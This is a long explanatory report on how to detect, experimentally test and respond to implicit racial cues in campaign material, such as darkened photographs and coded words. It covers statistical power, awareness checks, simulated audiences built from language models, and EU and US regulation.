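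If the whole picture is darker, the leaflet looks gloomier, which is ordinary for an attack. It may still work as a racial cue beside a line about crime, because the face is darker too. The reviewer should check whether the campaign gives pictures of its own candidate the same treatment. If only the face is darker, the campaign needs to explain why. There may be an innocent reason, such as removing the glare of a flash or using an automatic portrait tool. Glare usually covers the forehead and nose more than the rest of the face, so correcting it should darken the face unevenly. An even darkening that stops at the jaw and leaves the neck and hands unchanged is harder to explain as a glare correction.

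V also has a blind spot, because it uses only the highest of the three colour values. Suppose an edit changes a patch of skin as follows, on the usual scale from 0 to 255:

| | Red | Green | Blue | V | Saturation | Weighted brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 200 | 150 | 120 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| After | 200 | 120 | 80 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The skin is visibly deeper in colour, but V hasn't changed because it measures only the highest colour value, which is red and is the same in both versions. Saturation, the gap between the highest and lowest values divided by the highest, rises from 0.40 to 0.60. A standard weighted average of red, green and blue falls by about 14 percent. It gives green the most weight because human eyes are most sensitive to it. A reviewer should record all three measures, but they describe only the file. What a viewer sees also depends on the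 surroundings, since the same face looks darker against a white wall than against a grey one.

### Video and the upload problem

Video adds more ways for a face to change by accident. During the 2008 primaries, bloggers accused Hillary Clinton's campaign of doctoring debate footage because an advertisement showed Obama with darker skin and a wider face than in the original broadcast. Messing and colleagues note that FactCheck.org suggested that uploading the advertisement to the web could have changed it.

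The inspection procedure can test whether uploading made Obama's face darker and wider. A reviewer would match the advertisement to the original broadcast frame by frame, since a face gets lighter and darker as it turns towards the lights. If uploading caused the change, the debate set, the on-screen lettering and anyone else in the shot should also be darker and wider, and the campaign's other uploads from that week should show a similar shift. If only Obama's face changed, uploading can't be the explanation. The reviewer should also compare the version shown to voters on television, because it would not contain a fault that arose in the web copy.

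## Testing paired versions on an audience

Researchers can establish by measurement that someone darkened a face, but to learn how the darker face affects voters, they have to show different versions to different people and compare their responses. The same experiment can test whether a cue works without people noticing it, although this is much harder to establish.

### The basic experiment

Suppose a researcher wants to test the invented lines about Dana Reed, one of which says "violent criminals" and the other "violent inner-city criminals". A full test would go like this:

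1. Several weeks beforehand, ask participants about their racial attitudes in a survey that covers many other subjects.
2. Assign each person at random to read a leaflet with one of the two lines. Everything else in the leaflet stays the same.
3. Ask what they think of Reed and of spending on prisons.
4. Run an awareness check. Start with an open question, such as what they remember about the leaflet. Then ask a forced-choice question, which offers a few answers and doesn't allow "don't know".
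5. Explain the purpose of the experiment.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if their opinions differ by more than chance would produce, "inner-city" caused the difference. To show that the phrase works unnoticed, the researcher needs both that effect and awareness-check results hardly better than guessing. If people can detect the phrase, it may have worked by persuading those who noticed it and agreed. A phrase that people can't detect but that has no effect is merely easy to overlook.

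The awareness check has to come after the opinion questions, because asking it first would reveal the cue. By then some people will have forgotten what they noticed. A researcher can reduce this problem by giving a separate, randomly chosen group the awareness check straight after the leaflet.

For awareness checks, *Studying unconscious processing* (Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, 2025) recommends asking people what they experienced and also giving them a forced-choice test on the exact feature that supposedly causes the effect. If the test covers something harder to detect, people will seem less aware than they were. The paper's recommendations were agreed by a vote among 32 researchers with differing views.

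Almost everyone who reads the leaflet will see the word "inner-city". In Mendelberg's theory, readers miss its racial meaning, so asking them which word appeared would test the wrong feature. It might be better to ask which of several groups the writer had in mind. That question may itself suggest a racial reading, but it would do so for readers of both versions.

People can also recognise the racial meaning without realising that it affected them. Stockart and colleagues exclude such cases from their definition of unconscious processing, which covers only content that people don't consciously perceive. They add that these cases raise some of the same issues, such as whether it is better to ask people what they experienced or to test them.

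### Why silence is weak evidence

Someone who was fully aware of a cue may not mention it because they forgot it, thought it unimportant or felt awkward about bringing up race. Mind Hacks' *Problems with Bargh's definition of unconscious* (2014) criticises a definition promoted by the psychologist John Bargh, under which an influence counts as unconscious if people don't report it at the time. Experimenters who use this definition will therefore find unconscious influence too often.

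Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, showed that people can notice things they don't report. In five experiments with about 25,000 people, participants did a demanding visual task while something unexpected appeared on the screen. In the first experiment, they judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on the fourth trial a red line appeared to one side. Afterwards, 28.6 percent said they hadn't noticed anything unusual. When these people had to guess which side the line had been on, 63.6 percent were right, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

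This shows that people who say "I didn't notice anything" may still have processed the line. It doesn't prove that they consciously saw it. Stockart and colleagues point out that unconscious processing could also produce correct guesses, and that there is currently no definitive way to tell the two explanations apart.

A forced-choice check can also miss awareness if too few people take it. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) describes a combined analysis of 67 experiments on a form of learning that researchers had considered unconscious. None of the experiments showed statistically significant awareness on its own, but the combined analysis showed it clearly. On average, each awareness test had only about a 20 percent chance of detecting real awareness. Although a small sample usually makes it harder to claim a discovery, *Increasing power for detecting awareness* (Lublinsky, Yaron and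 colleagues, 2026) explains that it makes an unconscious effect easier to claim, because that claim depends on finding no awareness.

Dropping everyone who noticed the cue and analysing the rest creates new problems. Awareness checks are noisy, so some people who noticed will answer wrongly and stay in the "unaware" group. Shanks simulated 200 people whose awareness scores were modestly correlated with their scores for the supposedly unconscious effect. The average effect was 101 in the whole group and still 64 among those whose awareness score was zero or below. Random error in the scores can produce such a result by itself. In a paired test, dropping people would also undo the random assignment. Only people who read "inner-city" could notice it, so the researcher would remove the most attentive readers from one group and keep their counterparts in the other.

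### Hits, false alarms and d′

A better check compares the answers of people who saw the cue with those of people who didn't. The hit rate, H, is the share of people who saw the cue and say so. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of people who say they saw it although they got the neutral version. A standard measure of how well people can tell the difference is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 16 percent becomes about −1. If people are only guessing, hits and false alarms are equally common and d′ is 0. The first two rows below are invented, and the third comes from Nartker and colleagues' fifth experiment.

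| Question | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the leaflet hint at anything about race? | 5% | 1% | 0.68 |
| Did the leaflet say where the criminals live? | 40% | 30% | 0.27 |
| Did you notice anything unusual? | 71% | 7.3% | 2.01 |

The answers in the first row distinguish the two versions better than those in the second, even though eight times as many people in the second row say yes. People in the first row are just reluctant to say yes, so the campaign could truthfully say that 95 percent of its readers saw no hint about race. False alarms are a particular problem with race and crime, since nearly half the viewers of a crime story without a suspect's picture later remembered a Black suspect. If 55 percent of viewers who did see a Black suspect remembered one, their answers would be barely better than guessing.

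Researchers should also compare d′ with the size of the effect. *Number processing outside awareness* describes how researchers usually infer unconscious influence from a clear effect on one task and near-chance performance on another. But a statistically significant effect can be tiny. The darker photographs of Obama changed word completion by about 0.07 standard deviations. Like d′, this is a distance between two averages measured in standard deviations, so a d′ of 0.2, which looks close to chance, is almost three times as large.

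A few attentive people could produce the whole effect. Suppose 10 percent of readers notice a cue and change their opinion by 0.7 standard deviations, while nobody else reacts. The average effect is 0.07. On a forced-choice question with two answers, those who noticed will be right and the rest will guess, so 55 percent of the answers will be right. With K people answering one question each, Lublinsky and colleagues' basic test divides the lead over chance by its standard error:

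(0.55 − 0.50) / (0.5 / √K)

With 100 people, the result is 1, well short of statistical significance, so the researcher might wrongly conclude that the cue worked unnoticed. The test would need about 620 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 10 percent who noticed.

Laboratory researchers can get precise results from fewer people by testing each person many times. In *Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach*, each participant completed five or six one-hour sessions, with about 500 trials at each time interval tested. The researchers also converted reaction times into a measure of accuracy to compare the priming effect directly with awareness. Repeated testing doesn't work for a campaign leaflet, because people know what to look for after the first awareness question.

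Even a convincing result applies only to the group as a whole. Mind Hacks warns against assuming that an influence found by comparing averages affected every participant's reasoning. Someone who says that "inner-city" made no difference to them may be right, because the phrase may have influenced only other people.

### Choosing what to measure

Researchers can look for an effect in what people say about politics or in indirect tasks meant to reveal associations.

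| Measure | What people do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and policy views | Choose a candidate or rate a proposal | People may say one thing and do another |
| Word completion | Fill in the missing letters of words such as L A _ _ | Few answers fit the stereotype, and some have innocent meanings |
| Reaction times | Decide quickly whether letters form a word | Needs many trials and is far removed from voting |
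| Implicit Association Test (IAT) | Sort faces and words, using the same key for one kind of each | Scores vary from one occasion to the next |
| Affect Misattribution Procedure (AMP) | Glimpse a picture, then rate an unfamiliar symbol | People may knowingly rate the picture |

*Taking stock of explicit and implicit prejudice* recounts that psychologists turned to indirect measures because racial discrimination persisted and they suspected its causes were partly unconscious. In one such measure, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), someone might press one key for both Black faces and negative words, and later one key for both Black faces and positive words. If they are faster with the negative pairing, researchers infer a negative association.

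In 2008 Mendelberg cited 61 studies that linked the IAT to behaviour, but later reviews are less encouraging. Benedek Kurdi and colleagues combined 217 research reports in 2019 and found an average correlation of only about 0.10 between implicit measures and behaviour towards other groups. Anthony Greenwald, who helped to create the IAT, and Calvin Lai reported in 2020 that the correlation between people's scores on two occasions averages about 0.5. That may be enough to compare large groups, but it is too low for judging individuals. If a researcher uses the IAT to measure prior attitudes, the noise roughly doubles the number of people needed to detect priming.

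A change in an implicit measure is also a poor guide to what people will do. Patrick Forscher and colleagues combined 492 studies in 2019 and found little evidence that changing people's implicit scores changed their behaviour. Sean Hughes, Jamie Cummins and Ian Hussey found in 2023 that the AMP's effects come largely from people who know that the picture is influencing their ratings, although researchers designed the test to capture influence that people don't recognise.

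Word-completion results can be unstable because they depend heavily on which words the researcher counts. Messing's rule for choosing three words produced a different set after he corrected his data, and a third set ("black", "poor" and "drug") in the replication. People gave only about 1.3 stereotype-related answers on average to the eleven fragments, so a few accidental answers make a large difference.

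Researchers can also ask people to write down their thoughts. In an experiment that Mendelberg reviews, David Domke gave people news articles about crime with or without terms such as "gangs" and "inner city". Of those who read the coded terms, 34 percent used these or related terms in their own comments, more than twice the share in the other group. Some may simply have been repeating the article.

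Failed replications in the wider research on priming are another reason for caution. One well-known claim was that words associated with old age made people walk more slowly. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) reports that independent preregistered studies have largely failed to replicate such effects. These failures weaken any argument that goes straight from "unconscious priming exists" to "this leaflet changed votes". They don't refute priming in the sense of giving an attitude more weight, or the very brief effects that laboratories measure over hundreds of trials. For a claim about an election, the main outcome should be votes or policy views. An indirect measure is at most a clue to how the cue works.

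### When to ask about attitudes

To measure priming, researchers need to know each person's prior attitude. If they ask just before showing the leaflet, the questions may bring race to mind for everyone, which was one of Mendelberg's objections to Huber and Lapinski's experiments. If they ask afterwards, the leaflet may change the answers.

An invented example shows how asking about racial resentment after people read the leaflet can mislead. Suppose that, among people who read the neutral leaflet, 100 score high on resentment and rate Reed 60 out of 100, while another 100 score low and rate her 40. A matching group reads the version with the cue. The cue changes nobody's rating of Reed, but it leads 20 people who would have scored low to give more resentful answers, which puts them in the high group. The high group's average rating is now 56.7, so the gap between high and low scorers is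 16.7 points instead of 20. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the cue made resentment matter less.

Experiments suggest that asking about racial attitudes before the treatment often does little harm. Albertson and Jessee (2023), in *Moderator Placement in Survey Experiments*, randomly asked people about racial resentment either before or after a question about spending on "welfare" or "assistance to the poor". The order made little difference to the results. Christiani, Kelly and Morgan (2026), in *Measuring racial attitudes pre-treatment in survey experiments*, compared asking no racial questions with asking one of three sets. They found no widespread bias, but did find bias when the questions asked people whether they endorsed stereotypes. Researchers who have to ask beforehand should therefore avoid such blunt questions.

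Scott Clifford and Geoffrey Sheagley compared questions asked just before an experiment with questions asked in an earlier survey, and found similar results in nearly every case. The exception was racial resentment, the attitude that matters most here.

Randomising the order helps to reveal the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs*, Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) proved that asking before the message, asking after it and randomising the order all fail to establish even the direction of an interaction without further assumptions, such as that asking first can push people's opinions in only one direction. Their example is an experiment in Kenya that compared a general campaign speech with one that also raised disputes over land. The land speech seemed to gain 25 to 50 percentage points more support among people who felt insecure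 about their land than among those who felt secure. But only the combined sample of 375 people gave a significant result, and that estimate relied on the assumption that the order of the questions mattered little.

An earlier survey wave is usually the best choice, because the leaflet can't affect answers people have already given, and people have time to forget the questions. However, Blackwell and colleagues note that some priming effects last for weeks. An earlier wave also costs more, and some people won't return. If 30 percent drop out, a researcher who needs 5,900 people at the end has to recruit about 8,400 at the start. The people who return may also be more interested in politics than those who don't.

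### How many people a test needs

For a simple comparison of two versions, the number of people needed per version is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

Here δ is the effect size in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. Messing's replication found an effect of 0.073, and detecting an effect of that size takes about 2,940 people per version, or 5,900 in total. If about half of voters support a candidate, that effect is a shift of 3.7 percentage points. To detect a shift of 1 point, which can decide a close election, a researcher would need about 39,000 people per version.

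A test with 200 people per version would detect the 0.073 effect only about 11 percent of the time. A campaign that ran such a test and reported "no significant effect" would have learned almost nothing, because the margin of error would be about 0.2 standard deviations either way. When a test this small does find a significant effect, its estimate must be at least 2.7 times the true effect.

Even fairly large tests can miss small effects. Messing's replication combined two experiments, with roughly 2,100 and 1,000 people. In both, people who saw the darker picture produced slightly more stereotype-related words, but neither result was significant alone (p = 0.113 and p = 0.177). Someone who had run only one of the experiments might have concluded that the picture had no effect. The combined result was significant (p = 0.040), but even with both samples, the chance of detecting an effect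 that small was only about 50%.

Priming can be even harder to detect because it is a difference between two effects. Suppose half the participants are high in resentment and half are low. Each estimate of the cue's effect uses only half the people, so it is less precise than the estimate of the overall effect, and subtracting one from the other combines their errors. The standard error of the difference is twice that of the overall effect, so detecting a difference as large as the overall effect takes four times as many people.

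| Effect on low scorers | Effect on high scorers | Average effect | Difference (priming) | People per version to detect the priming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.146 | 0.073 | 0.146 | 2,940 |
| 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.073 | 0.073 | 11,800 |
| −0.073 | 0.073 | 0 | 0.146 | 2,940 |

If the cue affects only resentful people, as in the first row, priming is no harder to detect than the average effect. In the second row, the cue affects everyone somewhat and resentful people more, which raises the number of people needed to detect priming to 11,800 per version. In the last row, the effects cancel out, so no sample is large enough to find an average effect, but 2,940 people per version are enough to find the priming. Priming is also harder to detect when the groups differ in size. In Messing's combined data, where only about a fifth of people were conservatives, the standard error for the darker picture's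 additional effect on conservatives' feelings towards Obama was over twice that for its effect on everyone else's.

Researchers can reduce these numbers by asking for people's opinions before and after they see the leaflet. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.8, the required sample falls by 64 percent, from 2,940 per version to about 1,060. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* reports that many researchers now use this approach to make their findings more precise. They often rely on an earlier study that concluded asking twice rarely distorts results, but that study included only six experiments, all with fairly practised survey-takers. Asking twice also wouldn't work well with an invented candidate, because nobody can rate the candidate beforehand.

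### Many cues and flexible plans

A campaign's material may contain dozens of suspected cues. If a researcher tests 20 harmless ones separately at the 5 percent level, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will appear to have an effect. Dividing the 5 percent threshold by 20 solves this, but each cue then needs about 5,600 people per version instead of 2,940.

Varying several cues in one leaflet often takes fewer participants than testing each cue separately. Suppose half the leaflets include the word "inner-city", half have a darker photograph and half open with crime instead of schools, with all eight combinations equally common. Every reader then helps test all three cues, so researchers can estimate the average effect of each from the same 5,900 people. The experiment would reveal much less about whether a cue works only in combination, for example if the darker face matters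 only beside "inner-city". Researchers should then repeat the test with new participants for any cue that stands out, because the most impressive result is partly luck.

Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis, main outcome, sample size and rules for excluding people before collecting data. A critic of Messing's original experiment claimed there were over 16,000 ways to analyse its data. Messing replied that very few of them would count as accepted practice. But even a few make a p-value of 0.04 hard to interpret.

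*Liberals and conservatives respond divergently to stereotype portrayals of race and gender* (Jiang and Shih, 2025) illustrates preregistration in practice. In four experiments, 5,125 Americans saw advertisements that matched stereotypes or departed from them, such as sportswear modelled by Black men or by Asian women. Jiang and Shih calculated that they needed 2,500 people for the last experiment, which also tested whether two factors jointly changed the effect, and planned to recruit 300 more to allow for exclusions. In the first experiment, they excluded 22 people who had finished in under five minutes, and they disclosed that they hadn't preregistered this rule so readers can judge whether it matters.

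Liberals and conservatives responded differently to the advertisements, so an average across both could have hidden the effects. But Jiang and Shih left out moderates. They also changed the people in the picture, which is a much larger difference than a darker shade or a single word. Their sample sizes would be too small to detect the effects of most implicit cues.

This kind of test exposes thousands of people to a message that may strengthen a prejudice. Afterwards, the researcher should tell each person which version they saw, what the other version said and why the difference might matter, but this may not undo the effect. In the autocomplete experiments, telling people about the assistant's bias after they had written didn't reduce its influence on their opinions. It is therefore safer to use invented candidates, and to avoid testing attacks on real ones shortly before an election.

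### Simulated audiences

A proper test can take thousands of people, so a researcher might ask a language model to simulate their responses instead. The researcher gives the model a description of a voter and a leaflet, then asks how that voter would respond.

Models can reproduce some overall results well. In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026) gave four OpenAI models descriptions of 3,880 Czech survey respondents, including their age, education, region, income and interest in politics. The models estimated how likely each person was to vote in the 2021 parliamentary election and for which party. The combined estimates came close to the official results.

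Matching totals is a weak test of whether the models represent individual voters accurately. GPT-4.1-nano gave 61 percent of the respondents no chance of voting, although Czech turnout was about 65 percent. The models' training data also extended to at least October 2023, so it could have included the election result. Neruda and colleagues tried to account for this by also prompting the models about the election without describing any respondent. They present the method as a way to explore what models have learned from their training data, and don't claim that it can replace surveys.

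A paired test also has to measure how a response changes when one word changes, and for whom. Neruda and colleagues describe earlier work by James Bisbee and others in which simulated survey answers had realistic averages but varied much less than people's real answers. Nearly half of the relationships between characteristics and opinions differed significantly from those in the human data, and a third of those ran in the opposite direction. Priming is this kind of relationship, so a simulated audience could get the average opinion of Reed right and still show resentful voters moving the wrong way.

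The reduced variation also leads researchers to plan tests that are too small. If simulated answers vary half as much as real ones, a shift of the same number of points will look twice as large in standard deviations. Simulating 100,000 voters instead of 1,000 doesn't help, because the larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of how the model answers.

A model may also have been trained on the research on "inner-city". If it predicts that resentful voters will respond to the phrase, it may be repeating a published finding from 2005 instead of predicting how today's voters would react. Newer models may imitate voters better than those in the Czech study, which are now several generations old, but they have probably also been trained on more text about well-known cues. The fairest test would use pairs that researchers have already tried on people but not yet published, and compare the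 model's predictions with the human results for each group of voters.

Until a model passes such a test, simulated audiences are most useful for preparation, such as finding confusing questions or choosing which ten of a hundred phrases to try on people first. They can't replace the awareness check, because a human reader may notice a cue that the model doesn't mention.

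## Responding when a cue is found

The easiest response to an implicit cue is to say publicly what the message implies. Anyone can do this without access to the sender's files, and it works for cues that involve no AI or editing. Researchers have studied it more than any other response, though their later results are less encouraging than the early ones.

### Naming the cue

Mendelberg's main evidence that exposure weakens an implicit appeal comes from the end of the 1988 campaign. She compared phases of the campaign using interview dates from a national election survey, and found that race shaped people's views of the candidates least in the last phase, after Jackson had called the Horton story a racial appeal.

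By Mendelberg's account, most commentators concluded at the time that Jackson's charge was untrue, and journalists adopted it as the usual interpretation only after Bush vetoed a civil rights bill in 1990. If the charge weakened the appeal anyway, Jackson only had to bring up race, not win the argument. That helps a candidate with a good case, but it also means that a false accusation might work.

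Tokeshi and Mendelberg (2015), in *Countering Implicit Appeals*, point out another possible explanation. News stories began to mention Horton's race, as well as show it, around the time Jackson spoke. That change in coverage may have weakened the appeal, whatever people thought of the accusation.

To separate the two, they ran experiments with white participants. In the main one, 766 people read an article about Michael Wells, an invented candidate in a Senate primary. A rival had attacked him for pardoning a former politician convicted of crimes that included assaulting a police officer. The article showed photographs of Wells and the convict, and the researchers varied whether each man was Black or white. Participants then read one of five replies from Wells or, in the condition where he ignored the attack, an unrelated story about YouTube. The table shows whether each reply raised ratings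 of Wells relative to his rival.

| Wells' reply | White Wells, Black convict | Black Wells, white convict | Black Wells, Black convict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the attack racial | Helped | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Calls it divisive, without mentioning race | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Gives reasons for the pardon | Helped | Helped | No clear effect |
| Gives reasons and calls the attack racial | Helped | Helped | Helped |
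| Changes the subject to the economy | Helped | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Calling the attack racial helped only a white candidate. It is hard to attribute even his gain to exposing the racial message, because he also gained by talking about the economy. Giving reasons for the pardon worked more widely. Wells explained that the trial judge had recommended it and that a bipartisan board had approved it unanimously, but many real candidates don't have such a strong defence.

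Finding no clear effect doesn't rule one out. If the researchers divided people evenly, each combination had only about 35 participants, and they used a strict significance threshold to account for the number of comparisons. When Wells was Black and linked to a Black convict, giving reasons produced a gain that fell short of that threshold.

Banks and Hicks (2019), in *The Effectiveness of a Racialized Counterstrategy*, ran an experiment about the 2016 election in which a politician called an implicit appeal by Donald Trump racist. They varied the politician's party and race. Racially conservative white people did not lower their support for Trump, but racially liberal ones thought less of him. Two replications gave the same result.

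A hypothetical example shows why this is awkward for Mendelberg's theory. Suppose racial conservatives rate an advertisement's sponsor 70 out of 100 and racial liberals rate him 30. After the accusation, the conservatives' rating stays at 70 and the liberals' falls to 22. If the groups are the same size, his average rating has fallen from 50 to 46, so the accusation looks like a success. But the gap between the groups has grown from 40 points to 48. Racial attitudes now affect people's ratings more, although the theory predicts that they should affect them less.

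Naming a cue should work best when people haven't noticed it and would object if they did. Many of Valentino, Neuner and Vandenbroek's respondents had already recognised the hostility and weren't disturbed by it. PsyPost's *Donald Trump’s 2024 election win increased the social acceptability of prejudice* describes research suggesting that open prejudice has become more acceptable. Naming a cue adds little for people who see it and don't mind, but it can still rally those who do mind, which seems to be what happened in Banks and Hicks' experiments.

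Campaigners have reported better results for a message that names race and also offers a motive. Demos' *Exposing racism works better than silence* describes an experiment in which activists visited 800 homes in Minnesota. They compared a reply that left race out with one that accused the candidate of setting people against each other to gain power for himself and "kickbacks for his donors". In The Nation's *New Study*, more than six in ten people of colour who had been receptive to a dog-whistle flier supported the progressive candidate after a similar message about race and class, compared with just under half after a purely economic message. The idea is promising, but people who wanted the message to succeed designed the Minnesota test. Even if all 800 homes had answered, the margin of error on the difference between the two replies would have been about 7 points.

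An accusation also has drawbacks. It shows the cue to people who had missed it, and it invites a counter-accusation. When Obama suggested in 2008 that an advertisement was meant to remind voters that he didn't look like the presidents on dollar bills, John McCain's spokesman accused him of playing "the race card".

The experiments suggest putting the facts first. For the invented "Soft on crime" leaflet with the darkened face, the candidate could say: "This leaflet shows my face 20 percent darker than the original photograph does. The wall and the podium haven't changed. Here is my record on crime." She or someone else could then say what the darker face implies. Nobody has tested this exact reply, but it gives reasons and contains a statement that people can check whether or not they accept the charge of racism.

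### Showing the change

That reply requires the original photograph. Viewers who see it beside the altered version can judge the difference for themselves, and a statement such as "face darkened, background unchanged" is much harder to dispute than "this picture is racist". Such a statement may also avoid a problem with ordinary labels. Partnership on AI reports that many people take even a neutral AI label as a verdict that the content is "true" or "false".

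There is little direct evidence that showing people the change works. None of the label experiments described earlier tested a before-and-after view, and warning people about a biased writing assistant did not stop it from influencing them. A paired test could test this by adding a third group that sees the altered picture together with the original.

The most developed design is a working prototype from Starling Lab, a joint project of Stanford University and the University of Southern California. The lab's *What Should a Nutrition Label for Synthetic Media Say?* (2026) describes the prototype, which is intended mainly for 3D scenes and AI-enhanced images. The label records the source material, any use of generative AI, whether the sources can be authenticated, later edits, and which parts of a reconstruction are uncertain. Viewers first see a coloured badge, which they can tap for a summary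 in plain prose. Experts can open the full record.

The list of edits would help a reviewer, but the badge could mislead everyone else. A green badge means that the source material is authenticated and nothing was generated, so a genuine mug shot chosen to make a racial point would get one. Test users also ignored the badge until they wanted it. The designers liked this, but a viewer who hasn't noticed a cue has no reason to check the badge.

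Starling Lab acknowledges other limits. The label disappears when someone exports a 3D scene as an ordinary video. Adoption is voluntary, and the organisations that need the label least are the most likely to adopt it. The lab also hasn't settled who should decide which changes are significant, so for now it lists all of them.

Archives help outsiders, who usually see only one version of a message. The Museum of the Moving Image's *1988 Bush VS. Dukakis* preserves a Horton advertisement made by an outside group, with a transcript. In the excerpted lines, the narrator describes the crimes and the "weekend prison passes" without mentioning race, so an archive that kept only the words would have lost the cue.

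The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to keep a searchable library of advertisements. Each entry must show the advertisement, who paid for it and the main targeting criteria, and must stay up for a year after the advertisement last ran. A reviewer could use such a library to discover that a campaign had written "working families" for one audience and "inner-city families" for another. But Meta and Google stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU in autumn 2025, shortly before new rules on political advertising began to apply, and the libraries don't include printed leaflets.

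| Form of disclosure | Status | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Edit history attached to the file | In use where software supports C2PA | Easily lost, and "colour adjustment" doesn't show the effect |
| Readable list of sources and changes | Prototype | Voluntary, and lost in some conversions |
| Original beside the altered version | Journalists and candidates do this case by case | Someone has to find the original |
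| Duty to keep source photographs | Proposal | Doesn't cover photographs that the campaign passed over |
| Public library of advertisements | Exists on large platforms | No printed leaflets, rejected drafts or originals |
| Library of every variant, with originals and exact targeting | Proposal | Exposes campaign strategy and burdens small campaigns |

For edited pictures, the most useful addition would be to require campaigns to keep the originals. Storage is cheap, and a campaign could keep the files private unless someone made a credible complaint. The requirement would also protect honest campaigns, which could prove that a photograph was already dark when they received it.

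### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI. The ban has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

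The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which must hold. Applied to the leaflet with the darkened face, they give a doubtful case that probably fails at the end:

1. **Someone markets, puts into service or uses an AI system.** A campaign that darkens the face with an AI editor meets this condition. A campaign that does it by hand does not.
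2. **The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.** Many of the Commission's subliminal examples are pictures flashed too briefly to register or sounds too quiet to notice, while the darkened face is in plain view. But the Commission also refers to people being unaware of an influence or of its effect on their decisions, which could describe an implicit cue. The campaign might reply that its software only edited a picture and deployed nothing on voters.
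3. **The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect.** It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made. Nobody has to intend this, and a likely effect is enough. Minor influence and lawful persuasion don't count, so an average shift of a point or two looks too small, even though it could decide an election.
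4. **The distortion causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.** The main kinds are physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, which wider harm to society may compound. Voting for a different candidate isn't obviously any of these.

The Commission adds that enforcers should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high, but it names elections as a sensitive context and gives incitement to violence against minorities as an example of physical harm. A chatbot that pushed thousands of people towards such violence could therefore fall under the bans, though an ordinary attack leaflet almost certainly would not.

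A companion ban covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a social or economic situation. The Act mentions ethnic and religious minorities as an example of people whose social or economic situation can make them vulnerable. But the ban protects the people whom the AI exploits. A message that stirs up majority voters against a minority exploits the majority's prejudice, which the ban does not list as a vulnerability.

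Article 5's newest ban shows how much easier enforcement is when a rule describes the content. Since 2 December 2026, it has prohibited AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent. An enforcer doesn't have to show how an image affected anyone's decisions, according to the text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). A similar rule for implicit cues would be hard to write, because a darkened face can be a printing fault on one leaflet and a racial cue on another.

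### American law and company policies

In the United States, the First Amendment rules out most bans of this kind. Political speech has the strongest protection, and a false statement isn't punishable merely because it is false. A federal appeals court struck down Ohio's law against false campaign statements in 2016, and in October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election content made with AI. Implicit cues would be even harder to regulate because they don't have to contain anything false.

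Laws that require factual disclosure have a better chance of surviving a legal challenge, though courts have rejected some of those too. The label "this photograph has been darkened" states a fact, whereas requiring a campaign to print "this photograph evokes a racial stereotype" would force it to express an opinion it rejects. Federal law forbids television stations to censor candidates' own advertisements, so stations can't block or edit the ones that use such cues.

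AI companies can set limits more freely than governments, which the First Amendment restrains. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibited all political campaigning. In September 2025, Anthropic narrowed its restrictions to uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or involve targeting voters. Companies revise these policies often, so a reviewer should check the version in force when a campaign made the piece.

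A ban on all campaigning avoids arguments about what a message means, but it also forbids a harmless campaign leaflet about library opening hours. A ban on deception allows that leaflet, but it also allows an accurate one that contains a racial cue. Both bans depend on the AI company recognising what a customer is doing, which is difficult when a request such as "make this photograph moodier" doesn't mention an election. Neither ban stops a campaign from running a freely downloadable model on its own computers.

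### Who decides what a cue means

People still have to judge the cases that measurement can't settle, and those who share a background may miss the same things. In the University of Washington's *How claims of anti-Christian bias can serve as racial dog whistles* (2024), one of the researchers explains that Black people did not hear claims of anti-Christian bias as white people did, but still recognised them as a dog whistle. A panel that includes both Black and white people would learn more than either group could alone, if it asked what people hear rather than what the speaker meant.

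Political differences matter too, because a reviewer may be quick to find fault with the other side. Suppose that reviewers flag 80 percent of real cues and 30 percent of innocent advertisements when the opposing party is the sender, but only 30 percent and 5 percent when it's their own. One panel consists of three of the sender's opponents and decides by majority. The other has three reviewers from each party, and at least two from each must agree. If the reviewers judge independently, the results are:

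| | Three opponents | Two of three from each party |
|---|---|---|
| Real cues flagged | 90% | 19% |
| Innocent advertisements flagged | 22% | 0.2% |

Requiring agreement across parties nearly eliminates false accusations, but the panel misses four out of five real cues. It would do better to publish the votes and reasons instead of a single verdict. "All three opponents and one of three supporters saw a reference to race" is more informative than "not flagged". Before the panel learns who sent the piece, it should also write down what changed. It should also invite the sender to reply.

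One serious objection to any such panel is that its power to declare a message racist will attract people who want to use it against their opponents, and the next government may appoint different members. Another is that the subjects that most often carry racial cues, such as crime and welfare, are also central to conservative politics, so even an impartial panel might flag one party more often, and candidates might avoid those subjects altogether.

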